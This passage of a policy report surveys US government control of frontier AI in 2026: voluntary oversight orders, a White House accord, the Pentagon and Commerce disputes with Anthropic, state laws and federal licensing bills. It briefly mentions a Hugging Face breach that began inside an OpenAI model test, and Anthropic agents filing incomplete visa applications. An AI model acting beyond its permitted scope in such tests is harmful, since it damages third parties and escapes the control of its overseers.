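4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. The order sets no standard that models must meet, gives nobody the power to refuse a release, and creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

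Executive orders are easy to reverse. In 2023, President Biden issued one that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supplies, to make developers report their largest AI training runs. President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office.

### Does the government license models in practice?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, describes a Senate bill that would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It adds in a parenthesis that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That claim seems to contradict the June order. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", but the order explicitly forbids such an approach.

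The order says only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence. It does not stop officials from using their powers under other laws, and a later section leaves those powers intact. A developer that declines to show the government its model under the order can therefore still face an export control from the Commerce Department. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) said the order creates a "voluntary framework with mandatory implications", because it sets up classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window before release.

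No general rule requires approval, but a company that has seen the government suspend a competitor's models has a strong reason to volunteer. Transformer's description still goes further than the public evidence, because a licensing system would cover every model of a certain kind, while the clearest known case of the government blocking a model affected one company for a few weeks.

Much of the framework is secret, so outsiders can't easily check it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had shared draft standards with the leading developers by late July but had published nothing by the end of the month. It also cites a Bloomberg report that officials were considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

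### An accord with a deadline

On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the accord commits the companies to internal controls on their models, outside review, board oversight and a team to check that the controls work.

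Five days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Transformer reports that the Force gave developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. The White House presented this as the companies' own commitment. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an auditor and form an internal team by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January.

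A company that missed these dates would be breaking a promise but not a law. When Trump announced the Force, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Breaking the promise could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the Force, and if a company falsely claimed to follow the accord, he could try to treat the claim as deceptive.

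Some members of the Force want more than promises. The Force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggests in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. Clayton has said the Force is considering mandatory incident reports. However, Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so the legal basis for either idea is unclear.

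### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first of two direct confrontations began over a Department of Defense contract. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026 it gave Anthropic a deadline to agree, and the company refused.

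On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created mainly to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging government systems. The label threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as the Defense Department.

The department relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a separate court in March. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Seven weeks after the confrontation began, the government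 could use the designation under one statute but not the other, and neither ruling was final.

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. But the law permits a good deal of surveillance, including searches of personal data bought from brokers, and AI makes that data much easier to combine. The Pentagon was also free to buy from another supplier, but punishing a company for refusing to help goes well beyond that.

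### The June directive

The second confrontation came in June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lau and colleagues report that the administration lifted the controls around the end of that month.

Export controls normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Congress exempted decisions under this law from the usual court review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but such cases are hard to win. Letting a customer use a model over the internet may not count as an export, since the customer never receives the model itself. The controls ended before the courts could settle that question.

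The five tests for placing a measure give different results for the two confrontations.

| | Pentagon measures | Commerce directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the state controls | One supplier and the contractors that use its products | One developer, though all users of the two models lost access |
| Permission before the act | No, but the label could cost the company customers | Yes, in effect, until the department lifted the controls |
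| Check by court or legislature | Courts intervened within weeks, with mixed results | Weak, because export law limits court review |
| Other uses of the data | Central to the dispute, since one of the forbidden uses was mass surveillance | Not at issue |
| Repeal | Officials or judges can remove the label | Officials ended the controls and could impose new ones |

Neither measure came close to total control of society. The directive was a severe form of intrusive control, and its greatest weakness was that the officials who imposed it also decided when it would end. The Pentagon measures received a proper hearing in court, but the use that Anthropic refused to allow could have affected far more people than any restriction on a developer.

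Officials also use milder pressure. In October, the press revealed that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. Clayton says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) officials immediately told the company to help those affected fix their systems and to prevent a repeat. The instruction was sensible, but he cited no law that required Anthropic to obey it, and the company could hardly have refused so soon after the other two disputes.

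### State laws

The states regulate more openly. The lawyer Jonathan Tam lists the main laws in *United States*. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* explains that the Illinois law has the same transparency rules as the other two and adds auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety policies.

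These laws are ordinary regulation. Nobody needs a state's permission to release a model, and no state official decides whether a safety plan is good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill, which suggests they expected it to be a light burden.

California may soon go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the cap would limit how much computing power a company could use to have AI do AI research. Enforcing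 that limit would require intrusive control, because inspectors would need to know what a company's chips were doing.

None of this was law in early December. The California legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to continue the work. Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks a court challenge is a bigger danger to it than Congress. The state can also act under existing law, and its attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the attacks on Hugging Face.

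### The federal bills

Three of the main bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards and leaves most of the checking to government-licensed private verifiers. Bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

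The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models improved and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three proposals, but note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

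The MONITOR bill would require a licence before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban superintelligence. Their plan also includes a pause, government powers of access and prison terms. In this report's terms, this would be total control of a technology.

The table compares these proposals with the rules that already exist.

| | Who decides | What someone inspects | Grounds for refusal | Right of appeal |
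|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director classifies models, and nobody rules on release | Cyber abilities, if the developer offers access | None stated | None under the order |
| State laws | The developer | Safety policies and incident reports, with outside audits in Illinois | None, since release needs no approval | Courts, if the state seeks a penalty |
| FRONTIER | The commerce secretary, informed by private verifiers | The developer's safety framework and practices | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Federal courts, by default |
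| SAFE AI draft | The commerce secretary, informed by government evaluators | Models, before internal or outside use | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Federal courts, by default |
| MONITOR | A regulator in the Commerce Department, informed by private verifiers | Advanced models, before release | Danger, as the regulator judges it | Federal courts, by default |
| Sanders–Casar plan | Congress, through a permanent ban | Systems that might be superintelligent | The system meets the definition of superintelligence | A criminal trial and appeal, where prosecutors seek prison |

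Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, unless another statute prevents it. Congress could narrow that right in the final text of a bill, as it did for export controls.

The definition in the Sanders–Casar plan would make the plan hard to enforce. It covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems capable of dominating humans. Prosecutors could claim that the first part already applies to some current models, which outperform most people on many tests. A company could reply that no model matches people at everything. Courts are reluctant to enforce criminal laws that do not make clear what is forbidden.

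A narrow definition can fail in the opposite way. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems to slow down or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might not have covered the breach, which began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

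### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at a minimum of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In early December, the bills stood as follows:

- FRONTIER had been before a House committee since July. On 19 November, its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would keep stronger state laws in force. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not joined it.
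- SAFE was a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They had released an outline on 19 November.
- MONITOR reached the Senate on 3 December, when Adam Schiff introduced it, according to his news release on Targeted News Service.
- Sanders and Casar had announced their ban in September. Casar repeated the call on 30 November, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.
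- The AI Kill Switch Act was in a House committee. Its author, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the old Congress ended.

Supporters must reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January. They will then need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that if Trump vetoes the bill, they will need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

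AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. Wiblin thinks Congress could still pass popular measures, such as whistleblower protections, or attach other measures to must-pass bills. Otherwise, federal control of frontier AI may depend on executive discretion until at least January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

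### The case for a licensing statute

A licence may be less dangerous to liberty than a voluntary accord, although it sounds more threatening. A licensing statute has to specify who decides and on what grounds. If officials refuse a licence, the company can challenge the decision in court, and journalists and legislators can examine it. Officials can achieve the same result informally with a telephone call that nobody else may ever learn of, and they never have to explain why they treated one company more harshly than another.

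American courts have ruled on this problem before. In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission could not ban a book, but police officers visited one distributor to ask what it had done about the lists, and the distributor withdrew the titles. In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission claimed only to give advice. In 2024, the Court confirmed that officials may not use threats to make private companies punish speech the officials dislike.

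These rulings help only a company that is willing to sue, and one that depends on government contracts or export licences may prefer to comply quietly. Congress could limit government pressure directly. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that a House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have addressed government "jawboning" of AI platforms. But a licensing law can define what the government may do about a model that really is dangerous, which a statute against pressure does not.

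### The case against it

Opponents of licensing worry that it would protect the largest companies from competition. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 4% of yearly sales from a developer with sales of $50 million, but only 0.004% from one with sales of $50 billion. Exempting small developers would help, but they would lose the exemption just as they began to compete with the leaders. The trade group NetChoice adds, in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that compulsory audits and data sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk.

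Large companies can also help write the rules, which is one route to capture. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than under existing law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since outlined a stronger law that would let the government block unsafe models. Hashim's criticism shows that legal limits on officials can reduce safety as well as protect liberty.

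The other worry is political control. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring any AI company worth at least $1 billion to have a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes conditions that go well beyond safety, including union representatives on boards and a ban on owning search engines. Some of these may be good policies, but a company whose existence depended on a vote in Congress would be careful not to offend the majority.

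A licensing law can also make informal pressure more effective. American broadcasters need licences from the Federal Communications Commission. In September 2025, the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and suggested that stations could lose their licences. ABC took Kimmel's show off the air within hours, without the commission having to open a case that a court could review, and brought it back the following week.

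This objection is serious for a law like MONITOR and less serious for FRONTIER, under which officials would need to show an imminent risk before stopping anyone. A licensing law could reduce the danger by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, requiring published reasons, setting a short deadline for decisions and sending refusals straight to a court. The danger also depends on the choice of regulator. All three main bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the president and suspended Anthropic's models in June.
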